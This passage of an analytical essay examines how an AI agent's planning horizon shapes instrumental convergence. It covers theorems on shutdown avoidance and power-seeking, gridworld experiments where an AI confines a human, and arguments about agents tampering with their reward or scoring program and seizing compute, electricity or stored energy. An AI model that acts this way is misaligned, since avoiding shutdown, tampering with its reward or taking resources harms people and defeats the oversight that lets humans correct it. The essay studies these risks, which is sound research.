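Adding end states makes little difference to an impatient agent. With a million end states instead of three, the chance of avoiding shutdown rises to about 55% at γ = 0.1 but to 99.5% at γ = 0.99.

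Delay has a larger effect. If the agent must pass through k states without a choice of where to go before it can pick one of the three end states, the same reasoning gives a chance of 0.5 + 0.25γ^k. The hub is the case k = 1.

| γ | 1 state before the choice | 10 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 58.7% | 50.0% |
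| 0.99 | 74.75% | 72.6% | 59.2% |

The entries shown as 50.0% are very slightly above a half, as the theorem requires, but the difference is too small to detect by watching an agent. A fixed end date does produce a real threshold. If the agent gives equal weight to the next ten steps and none to anything later, and the choice comes after ten states, the chance is exactly 50%. With a twenty-step horizon, it is 62.5%.

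POWER does not reflect any of this. The hub's POWER is 3/4 and the shutdown state's is 1/2, whatever γ is. POWER leaves out the reward in the state the agent is moving to, which is most of what an impatient agent cares about. Such an agent may therefore not be much more likely to go to a state that gives it much more POWER.

Turner and colleagues show that an action leading to more POWER can be optimal for fewer reward functions. In one of their examples, with γ = 1, an action leading to a POWER of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while one leading to a POWER of 2/3 is optimal for the other two thirds.

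### What an agent will pay to keep running

Counting how often agents avoid shutdown says nothing about how much they would sacrifice to do so. Suppose the shutdown state and the hub are both worth 0.5 per step and the best end state is worth 0.75, and that getting to the hub costs the agent c units of reward immediately. Going to the hub is still worthwhile if

c < 0.25γ/(1 − γ).

With the same goal, a more patient agent will give up more to avoid shutdown. It will give up at most about 0.03 units at γ = 0.1, 0.25 at γ = 0.5, 2.25 at γ = 0.9 and 24.75 at γ = 0.99. The last figure is far more than the agent can earn in any single step.

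Patience can also make an agent seek shutdown. If the best end state were worth only 0.25, the same formula would give the amount the agent would give up to reach shutdown rather than avoid it. If a designer managed to make a very patient agent prefer shutdown, the agent would be willing to go to great lengths to bring it about. With a short horizon, less is at stake either way, so a small loss or penalty is more likely to determine what the agent does.

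### The same behaviour at a different discount factor

Lowering γ has these effects only if the rewards stay the same. Turner and colleagues prove that in any finite world of this kind, for any reward function and any γ between 0 and 1, one can construct another reward function with exactly the same optimal policies at a different γ. *Reward Tweaking*, described earlier, learned altered rewards for a similar purpose.

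One construction adds the value of the future to the present reward. Each state's new reward is its total value to the patient agent, minus the new, lower γ times the value of the best state the agent can move to next. If moves are uncertain, the highest expected value replaces the value of the best next state.

In the last example, with γ = 0.99, shutdown is worth 50 in total, the hub 74.75 and the best end state 75. For an agent with γ = 0.1, the new rewards are 45 for shutdown, 67.25 for the hub and 67.5 for the best end state. This agent barely looks beyond the next step, but it still goes to the hub because the hub's immediate reward is now higher than shutdown's.

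In the hub example, a low γ reduces the influence of future options only because the rewards are independent, meaning that a state's reward is no higher when it leads to good states. But people who design reward schemes often want to reward progress, because an agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Even if the theorems described real AI systems exactly, concluding that an AI would disempower people would take several more steps. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that he thinks writers on instrumental convergence often conflate. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things. The third, which the argument for existential catastrophe needs, is that agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded,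 humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, few rob banks, and very few try to rule the world. Showing that power is useful therefore doesn't show how much of it an agent will seek, or how much harm to others it will accept to get it.

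A planning horizon affects all three claims. A short-sighted agent benefits from power only if the power arrives soon enough, and even then the benefit is limited. If an agent with γ = 0.9 can earn at most 1 unit of reward per step, its total discounted reward can't exceed 10. An aversion to theft of more than 10 units would stop it from ever stealing. At γ = 0.99 the limit rises to 100, so the same aversion might not be enough.

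This bears on a kind of misalignment that Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", where an agent values some goal so highly that achieving it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. A short horizon makes swamping harder because there is less future reward to outweigh that harm. But the limit assumes that reward per step has a ceiling and that the agent's aversion to theft counts in full when it acts. If the agent minds only the later consequences of theft, discounting shrinks the aversion too. A short horizon also does not address what Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting", where the agent gives too little weight to human disempowerment.

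An agent that does not care what happens more than an hour from now gains nothing from holding power permanently, but it could still do permanent damage while pursuing something it wants within the hour.

Thorstad also makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. One is that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. An AI that avoids shutdown would be harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower people, but avoiding shutdown isn't evidence that it would try. This seems right, and for short-sighted agents the theorems are even weaker evidence of that risk, since the conjecture about accumulating resources was only for γ near 1.

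Another objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of everything in the other rooms, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers could solve the problem by offering AIs a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would realise that these states are all much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. In the second case, Thorstad argues, counting states is not a good way to predict what the agent would do.

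The hub example has the same weakness. If nine harmless end states, behind a hub of their own, replaced the shutdown state, a very patient agent would choose one of them 75% of the time because they would be nine of the twelve end states. A very short-sighted agent would do so only 50% of the time, so it is also harder to tempt with Dreamland. And if the original three end states always had the same reward, the chance of avoiding shutdown would be 50% at every γ. The percentages depend on drawing each state's reward separately, and the number of states depends partly on how the modeller divides up the world.

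Even without counting, there is still a reason to expect AIs to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for making coffee, which, like Omohundro's chess robot, can earn nothing after it is deactivated. This is true whether the agent plans ten minutes or ten years ahead, as long as the shutdown would come before the coffee is ready.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffled rewards are irrelevant because an agent acts on the values it has. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to those outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Similarly, he expects a superintelligent AI with reasonable training data to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, however many worse outcomes one could list.

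This is a good objection to reading 74.75% as a forecast. It is reassuring only to the extent that training reliably produces the intended values, and Thorstad's evidence for that is fairly thin. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, given the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and it refused. This suggests that the model can identify the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent would act when the wrong option earned more reward.

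According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but denies that this gives them a reason to disempower people. Having fewer people to interact with may itself close off options. A bias towards keeping options open is also different from a bias towards making them as secure as possible, so an agent might avoid closing off an option but do nothing to protect it.

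The bias may be very small for a short-sighted agent. In the hub example, γ = 0.1 gives 52.5% instead of 50%. Gallow's reason for leaving people alone is also weaker for such an agent, since much of what people could offer it would come later.

### Near-absolute power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that power is a convergent goal. He wanted a result that didn't depend on discounted rewards or on a particular kind of world. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. Its goals are random. Every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, and it can have any set of preferences except indifference to everything.

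Tarsney defines power as the range of probabilities over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position allows everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. He suggests that money, energy and compute might extend the range in every direction, though he admits that this involves quite a bit of idealization.

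Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but still informative, because an agent that is sure to prefer a more powerful position will also accept some risk to reach it.

However, he also proves that no ranking can put every pair of positions in order of power and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8.3% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disastrous outcome prefers the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one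 outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Ranking either position as more powerful would fail to predict one of these choices.

This problem mostly disappears near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is the best position an agent can have for achieving its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. He thinks it may predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where such control is out of reach for even the strongest.

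Tarsney's model includes no discounting, so applying it to short horizons takes an extra step. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step now and could earn the maximum of 1 with near-absolute power. Getting that power takes ten steps, during which it goes on earning 0.5. If the attempt fails, the agent earns nothing from the start. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below

γ¹⁰/(1 + γ¹⁰).

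If gaining power takes ten steps, the agent will accept a 47% chance of failure at γ = 0.99, a 26% chance at 0.9, and only about a 0.1% chance at 0.5. If it takes 1,000 steps, even an agent with γ = 0.99 will accept only about 0.004%. As Tarsney expected, the agent also accepts much less risk when its prospects without power are good. If it already earns 0.9 per step, the acceptable risk at γ = 0.99 and ten steps falls from 47% to 9%.

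Given these numbers, a short-sighted agent needs to be almost sure of success before it seeks power that takes a long time to gain. A system that could take control quickly and safely would still have a reason to do so, but taking control of a world with many people, companies and other AI systems would presumably be slow and risky.

A short horizon also narrows the range of outcomes an agent cares about, which could make near-absolute power over those outcomes much easier to get. Suppose an AI cares only about its score on a task that ends in an hour. If it can edit the program that calculates the score, it can get any score it likes with near certainty. By Tarsney's definition, this is absolute power, at least over everything the agent cares about. Tarsney's reasoning then implies that many such agents would be tempted to take control of the scoring program or the machine they run on. An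 AI that wanted to reshape the next thousand years would gain much less from controlling either.

Whether anyone loses when an agent gains power depends on what the agent takes control of. Tarsney notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. His example is a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that whoever suggests a topping will get it. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing the others' power. But when two users need the same hour on the same chip, giving it to one deprives the other.

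## Simulations of a human and an AI sharing one space

The theorems about POWER describe one agent acting alone, so they can't show whether its gain is anyone else's loss. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) looked for such losses by putting a simulated human and a simulated AI in the same maze. They compared short-sighted agents with far-sighted ones. They did the work at Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded.

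### One agent in the maze

The maze is a gridworld with 31 open cells on a 7×7 grid. At each step, an agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Each cell gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and POWER is the agent's average prospects over many such draws.

With a single agent and γ = 0.01, POWER was about the same at every junction, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends. An agent that cares about little beyond its next step benefits mostly from having several cells to choose from, and their location in the maze hardly matters. With γ = 0.99, POWER was highest around the middle of the maze. Two junctions with the same number of exits now differed in POWER because one was within seven steps of every cell and the other was at least ten steps from the far corner. The same difference between low and high γ appeared on an irregular map of 220 cells.

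A longer horizon therefore concentrates POWER in fewer places. This hints that far-sighted agents might compete for those places, although an experiment with one agent can't test it. The concentration is also relative, and the differences between cells can be small. As γ approaches 1, every cell in such a maze approaches the same POWER, because a very patient agent can walk to its favourite cell from anywhere, and starting in the middle only saves it a few steps. Being shut in a dead end would be a much larger loss, but that can't happen to an agent that is alone.

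### Adding a second agent

In the two-agent version, the human learns first. For each of many random reward functions, the simulation finds the human's best policy while the AI moves at random, as if it were part of the natural environment. Harris and simonsdsuo then freeze the human's policies and let the AI learn the best response to each of them. This order reflects their expectation that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that, from its point of view, people would seem to stand still.

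The agents' goals are statistically independent, so knowing the human's goal gives no information about the AI's. The formula for POWER is the same as for one agent, except that a state now consists of both agents' positions, and the average covers both agents' reward functions.

The AI's POWER still measures the most reward it could get, given how the human behaves. The human's POWER measures only the reward that the human's frozen policy gets after the AI has started to optimise, and that policy suits a world in which the AI moved at random.

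Each agent can be in any of 31 cells, which makes 961 pairs of positions. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated both agents' POWER for every pair, then the correlation between the two agents' values. If the correlation is negative, positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. On a smaller 3×3 grid, the correlation was 1 when the agents had identical goals and about −0.5 when their goals were independent. The POWER correlation rose to zero when the correlation between the agents' rewards was about 0.2. Harris and simonsdsuo call the negative result for independent goals "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

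They ran the maze under two rules. Under one, the agents can stand in the same cell and pass through each other. Under the other, they can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 pairs. The correlations were:

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

### Why the agents are opposed even when they can't touch

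The top row is negative, which is surprising. Agents that pass through each other can't block a corridor or take a cell, so they have nothing obvious to compete for.

This happens because the simulation assigns rewards to pairs of positions, so each time the AI moves, the human faces a new set of rewards for every cell it could enter. The agents can occupy the same cell, so if each agent's reward depended only on its own position, neither agent's POWER would depend on the other's position, and the correlation across the 961 pairs would be exactly zero at any γ.

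A rough calculation, which is not from the posts, shows how this affects short-sighted agents. Suppose only the next step counts and the human has four possible moves. The human doesn't know where the AI will go, so it judges each move by the average reward over the AI's possible positions. The more random numbers are averaged, the closer the result tends to be to 1/2, so the best of the four moves is worth less when the AI has more options, about 0.67 with three and about 0.65 with four. The AI knows the human's frozen policy and can take the best of its own options, which is worth 0.75 with three and 0.80 with four.

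Moving the AI from a corridor to a junction therefore lowers the human's POWER and raises the AI's. In one example from Harris and simonsdsuo, using the maze at γ = 0.1, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in a corridor and 0.653 when it is at a junction, close to the calculated values. They also found that the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was.

In the one-step calculation, the human would do just as badly if the AI kept moving at random. The human loses because it can't predict the AI's next position, and the AI gains nothing from that loss. The −0.54 is therefore weak evidence that a short-sighted AI would work against people, but it suggests that a powerful agent with unrelated goals can make life harder for others just by having more freedom to move.

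### What exclusion does to short-sighted agents

Forbidding the agents to share a cell makes each cell a simple rival resource. With γ = 0.1, this rule made the agents slightly less opposed, weakening the negative correlation from −0.54 to −0.45.

Each agent now loses a move when the two stand next to each other. In the example above, an AI in the corridor position is right beside the human, who can no longer step left. The human's POWER in that case fell from 0.680 to 0.640. With the AI at the junction, the human's POWER barely changed, from 0.653 to 0.651. The human now had slightly more POWER with the AI at the junction, although the AI had more options there.

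The AI's POWER was also lower when the two were adjacent. Adjacent positions are therefore bad for both agents, which makes their preferences more similar. Harris and simonsdsuo describe this as collaborating to avoid each other. That seems to overstate it, since neither agent gains anything from the other's freedom, and two agents can avoid the same positions without cooperating. Being adjacent matters even to a very short-sighted agent because the disadvantage takes effect on the next move.

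### The dead end

With γ = 0.99, the same rule had the opposite effect. It lowered the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45 because it gave the AI a way to confine the human.

The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right. If the human is inside and the AI stands at the entrance, the human can't get out. The human's POWER was much lower in the two cells where the AI could trap the human. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in one of those cells and the AI was two steps from being able to block the corridor.

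At its best position, the AI has not yet blocked the corridor. Having the option to block it raises the AI's POWER, but keeping it closed would require the AI to stay at the mouth and give up its own freedom to move. Blocking is worthwhile for some of its random goals, though presumably not for all of them.

The AI's reason for wanting the human in the corridor also depends on how the simulation assigns rewards. Some of the AI's best rewards may require the human to be in a particular place, and a human free to pursue its own goals would usually leave. If the AI's reward depended only on its own cell, it would gain little by trapping the human. To do so, it would have to stand at the corridor's mouth, and it would stand there anyway if that cell gave it the highest reward. The result is better evidence about an AI that benefits from controlling what people do than about one that wants the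 space they occupy.

Harris and simonsdsuo tried different values of γ and noticed that positions from which the AI could trap the human began to give it a visible advantage only somewhere above 0.9, and fairly abruptly. They call this observation anecdotal and did not publish the data. Averages over random goals usually change smoothly with γ, as the chance of avoiding shutdown did in the hub example, so the change was probably steep rather than a true jump. It may also have looked more sudden on a coloured map, where a position stands out once it overtakes the others.

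A threshold in that region would fit the payback calculation. In that toy model, a two-step seizure that raises income by a tenth is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.95, and here too the AI has to spend steps reaching the mouth of the corridor before blocking it is any use. But the threshold would depend on the maze. A longer walk to the corridor would presumably raise it, and a larger gain from trapping the human would lower it.

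### How to read the four correlations

The short-sighted pair was more opposed than the far-sighted pair when the agents could share a cell, and equally opposed when they couldn't. The experiment's correlations therefore don't support the conclusion that short-sighted AIs compete less with people.

The opposition has a different source in each AI. The short-sighted AI values junctions, and its freedom of movement happens to inconvenience the human. The far-sighted AI also values being able to confine the human. This distinction matters more for safety than a difference of 0.1 in a correlation, but the evidence for it comes from one corridor in one maze.

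The correlation also doesn't measure how much anyone loses. It would stay the same if every difference in the human's POWER were a hundred times smaller. In the short-sighted example, the human's POWER changes by only a few hundredths, whereas a human shut in a dead end could lose access to most of the maze for as long as the AI stays at the entrance.

The human and the AI always had the same γ, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's horizon from that of the human's. The published results don't include a short-sighted AI among people who care about next year, which is probably the case that matters most for AI policy. They also don't cover the wide range between the two horizons tested. At γ = 0.1 an agent cares about little more than the next step, while γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, many times longer than it takes to cross the maze.

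### Limits of the maze

As in the hub example, POWER doesn't predict what an agent will do. The maps show where the AI could benefit from trapping the human, but not how often it would go there. The correlation also gives every pair of positions equal weight, including pairs the agents might rarely or never reach.

The simulated human never adapts to the AI. It keeps following a policy it learned when the AI was moving at random, whereas a real person who had been trapped once would avoid that corridor, ask someone for help or switch the machine off. Harris and simonsdsuo chose this setup to represent an AI that has already become dominant, so the result can't be evidence that an AI would become dominant. Early tests suggested that the human was more vulnerable later if it had learned alongside an AI that moved in a fixed pattern instead of at random.

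Cells are also a poor stand-in for energy or compute. Nobody can store them, use them up, buy them or build more. An agent can also occupy only one cell at a time, whereas an AI that acquired a second data centre would still have the first.

Harris and simonsdsuo say they showed only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran and that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples. They claim to have shown that certain effects can occur, but not how common or strong those effects are. They suggested testing sparser rewards and more realistic physical interactions, and checking whether abrupt changes at high γ are widespread. Gladstone AI released its code as POWERplay so that others could run such tests, but nobody seems to have published a replication of the corridor result.

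### Experiments that measured behaviour

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) describes an earlier experiment that comes closer to a contest over resources. In a game called Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

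Both agents learned by trial and error, over 40 million steps in the main experiment. They fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives future rewards more weight, also fired more, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later, when the agent can collect apples undisturbed. When apples were very plentiful, even these agents did not learn to attack, since neither agent could collect apples as fast as they grew back.

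This experiment is stronger evidence than the maze that patience can make agents more aggressive over a scarce resource, because it measured what the agents did, an apple taken by one agent was unavailable to the other, and both agents could adapt. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. However, the agents were simple and acted on learned habits instead of reasoning about each other. Patience can also have the opposite effect. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), most of the language models tested cooperated more in a donation game when future payoffs counted for more (a higher discount factor).

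In the later work closest to the maze, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an AI assistant to help one person on a 5×5 grid while a bystander pursued separate goals. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later, and compared this with the same grid when the assistant acted at random. Across 400 random layouts, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and which of two training objectives was used.

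Some of these assistants blocked the bystander much as the AI in the maze could. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box would never have helped the user. The 96% figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps and that tried to infer the user's goal. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. Other assistants could also freeze the bystander but tried to maximise the user's influence over the future instead. They reduced the bystander's influence in only 27% of layouts. They already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to stop it.

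As in the maze, the bystander followed a fixed policy and never learned to respond. Yang and colleagues did not vary the horizon, and their assistants learned from rewards summed over whole episodes. The study therefore can't show how far ahead an assistant must look before it confines someone. But freezing takes a single action and works at once. If it also helped the user within a step or two, an assistant with a very short horizon would have the same reason to do it.

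In 106 layouts where the assistant had harmed the bystander, Yang and colleagues trained it to increase the influence of both the user and the bystander. The bystander's influence rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes making human power the AI's objective, and its gridworld results suggest that even such an AI might sometimes refuse to let people pause it.

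## When taking energy or compute would mean harming people

Benefiting from more compute doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to harm people. Suppose an agent at a university wants 100 processors. At 3 a.m., 400 processors in the university's cluster are idle, so the agent could take 100 without permission and not slow anyone's work. By 11 a.m. every processor is busy, and taking 100 would stop someone's climate model. The agent's goal and planning horizon are the same in both cases, and the difference is whether anyone else is using the processors.

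Even at eleven, the agent can instead rent processors from a cloud company, ask the climate researchers for some of theirs, or wait until night. Waiting is often the cheapest option, but it doesn't help an agent that cares only about what happens before noon.

The agent will take from other people only if

G − A > wL

where G is its gain from taking the resource, A its gain from the best harmless alternative, L the people's loss and w the weight it gives that loss. Suppose taking the processors is worth 10 to the agent and costs the researchers 50. If renting is worth 9, the agent steals only if w is below 0.02. If it has no alternative, it steals whenever w is below 0.2. A short horizon usually lowers G, but it can lower A as well, and when A falls further than G, the agent has more reason to take from people than a patient agent would.

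G also depends on whether the agent already has enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers why an AI would use all the sunlight when it could stop at a few gigawatts. He argues that if a company's AI stopped at one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another AI. He also argues that a goal covering everything an AI can model is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. If training produces a jumble of goals, at least one of them will probably always benefit from a little more energy.

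If that is right, it counts against short horizons too, because a time limit is part of the extra machinery. But Yudkowsky's evidence is weak. He describes an OpenAI model that kept working on a hacking test after the test software broke. This shows persistence within a task, but a system could be that persistent without caring about anything after the task ends.

### A world divided into regions

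Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved some simple theorems about when an agent with one given goal will take resources from parts of the world that the goal doesn't concern. Turner and colleagues instead averaged over many possible goals.

Their world consists of separate regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each one. Some actions need resources, some use them up and some produce more. The agent's utility is a sum over regions, and it is indifferent to a region if that region's state doesn't affect the sum.

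A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that doesn't permanently use up any resources and eventually yields new ones. For example, making solar panels takes a lot of energy at first, but the panels later generate enough to replace it. If a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent is indifferent to, and it doesn't need resources that the agent's best plan uses elsewhere, then at least one best plan includes taking resources from that region. This result is weak because another equally good plan might leave the region alone. If the new resources allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.

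The same holds for an agent that cares a little about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most 3, and the extra resources would add more than 3 elsewhere, the agent takes them.

Nothing so far implies that anyone would be harmed, because putting solar panels in an empty desert would count as taking resources. Harm appears in an example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently, to get one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip a bit elsewhere. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

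Suppose people live in a region whose bits are 0110 and like it that way. An agent that is indifferent to the region will burn essentially all of it for energy to use elsewhere, provided there are enough 0s left to flip. An agent that cares about the region might burn one 0 and use the energy to flip the other, leaving three 1s and a ruined bit. The people lose their pattern in both cases, since even the agent that cares about their region wants it full of 1s.

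Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent won't leave people alone by default, and will trade with them only if it gains more from trade than from force. They think it is reasonable to expect trade while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but not after that.

### Adding a deadline

In this model, the agent can take any number of steps before it halts, and only the final state counts. An agent that takes a million steps to strip the human region therefore does as well as one that takes ten.

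A deadline changes the result. The following version is not from the paper. Suppose the human region has 100 bits and one other region, which the agent cares about, has 100 zeros. The agent starts without energy, and at each step it can burn one bit and flip one bit in each region. With unlimited time, it burns the whole human region and turns all 100 zeros into 1s.

If the agent has eleven steps, it can flip at most ten zeros, because energy from one step becomes available at the next. It can get the ten units of energy it needs by burning ten zeros it wouldn't have time to flip, so it gains nothing from burning the human region. The agent runs short of spare zeros and does better by burning human bits only when the deadline is longer than 51 steps.

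A short deadline therefore leaves idle some resources that a patient agent would have used, and an agent can get the energy it needs from those. But its goal gives it no reason to avoid the human region, since a human bit gives as much energy as any other. If the spare zeros were five steps away and the human region were adjacent, the agent would start with the human region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give energy figures for the real Earth. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds on the order of 10⁸ joules. They argue from these figures that stripping the biosphere would be worth the effort even if the asteroid belt has far more energy, because an agent could harvest both.

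An agent's planning horizon also affects what it takes. Living matter holds roughly ten days' worth of sunlight, so an agent that cares only about the next day gets about ten times as much energy from burning what grows on a field as from collecting the light that falls on it. Over a year, the light provides about 36 times as much energy as the plants. A patient agent might use both, but a short-sighted one has reason only to burn the plants.

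An agent with a short planning horizon would probably rather take energy that is ready to use, such as diesel in a hospital's backup tank or water behind a dam, than burn forests. Even with perfect conversion, a 100-megawatt data centre would use about nine hectares of average forest every day, and somebody would have to cut and dry the wood first. But other people stored the diesel and water for times of need, so using them up could do a lot of harm for a small, brief gain.

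The model leaves out much that matters for AI systems today. Its agent knows how every action will turn out and stands outside the world it acts on, and other agents appear only as predictable parts of a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the model can't be used to predict when an agent with limited abilities would start behaving this way.

### Competing for every joule

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a starker conclusion in a 2022 paper in *AI Magazine*. Cohen and Hutter summarised it for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation.

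Their example is a box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads this number and sends it to a learning agent as a reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as matching either the number on the box or the number the camera saw. A clever agent will test which explanation is right by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number the camera sees, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

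Although the piece of paper needs no energy, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would still harm people because its goal is to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling people could all damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce that risk a little further. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen adds that the agent would use an extraordinary amount of energy to guard against a remote chance of a comet, leaving people none to grow food.

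The conclusion also assumes that an agent could gain this much power and that it would beat people in a direct contest. It depends, too, on the agent planning for "forever". Suppose a comet has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the camera in any year. Over an endless future this will almost certainly happen, so an agent that cares about all of that future has a lot to gain from a shield. The chance that it happens in the next hour is about one in nine billion. An agent with no other use for energy would accept even the tiny gain from removing that risk if it had to give up nothing for it. But nobody can build a comet shield in an hour, so an agent with a one-hour horizon has nothing to gain from trying.

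A more immediate problem for the one-hour agent is that a person might walk in and remove the paper. The agent would have good reason to lock the door, which takes hardly any energy. Its short horizon therefore removes its motive to compete for the world's electricity, but not its motive to keep people away from the camera. Cohen and Hutter seem to have recognized how much depends on the horizon, since they suggested, among other things, a possible ban on agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation around people.

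### Compute over days and years

The world's supply of chips is fixed over a weekend. If an agent takes control of 1,000 busy processors from Friday night to Sunday night, their users lose 48,000 processor-hours, and no factory can make replacement chips in time. In this sense a short horizon makes competition harsher, because the agent can gain time on a busy chip only by taking it from someone else.

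However, the agent may not be able to use much of what it could take. If its task splits into only 50 parts that can run at the same time, the other 950 processors won't help it before Monday. It could redesign the task to use them all, but that would also take time.

Over several years, manufacturers can make more chips, so one user's gain need not be another's loss. But an agent with years to work can also find many more uses for them. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and supply grows by 10% a year. People always use 90 units, and an AI starts with 5 and doubles its use every year. (These numbers are invented.)

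| Year | Supply | People's use | AI's use | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 110 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 121 | 90 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 133 | 90 | 40 | 3 |
| 4 | 146 | 90 | 80 | −24 |

There is enough for everybody for three years, and the surplus grows for the first two. In the fourth year, somebody has to go without. This shortage would never happen if the AI's use levelled off at 40, or if supply grew as fast as the AI's use. A long horizon therefore makes conflict avoidable, but conflict may still occur, depending on whether the AI's demand has a ceiling.

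An agent with a one-year horizon has less reason to keep doubling, because part of the benefit of each expansion would arrive after its horizon ends. But people could run a long series of such agents, each leaving its successor a somewhat larger operation, and none of them would have planned for the shortage in the fourth year.

### Electricity over hours and decades

The supply of electricity can grow more within a few hours than the supply of compute can. Power stations with spare capacity can burn more fuel, so a data centre that draws an extra 100 megawatts at three in the morning may deprive nobody. On a winter evening when every station is running at its limit, the same demand could force the grid operator to cut off other users, possibly homes or hospitals that have nothing to do with computing. By contrast, when an agent takes a busy chip, whoever was using it loses out first.

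Stealing compute that is in use also has different effects from running idle compute. A processor uses electricity whether it runs its owner's program or a thief's, so an agent that takes over a data centre already running at full load gets the electricity too, without increasing demand on the grid. An agent that starts thousands of idle processors takes no computing from anyone but does increase demand. A short-sighted agent might find the two equally attractive, though the first harms the data centre's users and the second harms other electricity users.

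Electricity supply grows slowly. A solar farm can take a year or two to build once it has land, permits and a grid connection, and a nuclear plant often takes a decade or so. An AI with a horizon of a month would therefore treat the supply as fixed, so that getting more would mean taking it from other users. An AI with a horizon of thirty years could pay for new power stations instead of taking anyone else's supply. It could also keep expanding until it competed with people for the land, fuel and sunlight they depend on, as in Cohen and Hutter's argument.

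At present, the competition for chips and electricity is between human buyers. Companies order processors and contract for power, bidding against each other and other industries. If this raises a household's electricity bill, that is a real loss, but it is not evidence that any AI system has a goal of acquiring electricity. The buyers have their own instrumental goals and mostly fairly long planning horizons, since a data centre takes a long time to pay for itself.

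### Would a powerful AI spare people because it costs so little?

Writers who disagree about almost everything else on this topic agree that a very powerful AI would give up a tiny share of what it could have by keeping people alive.

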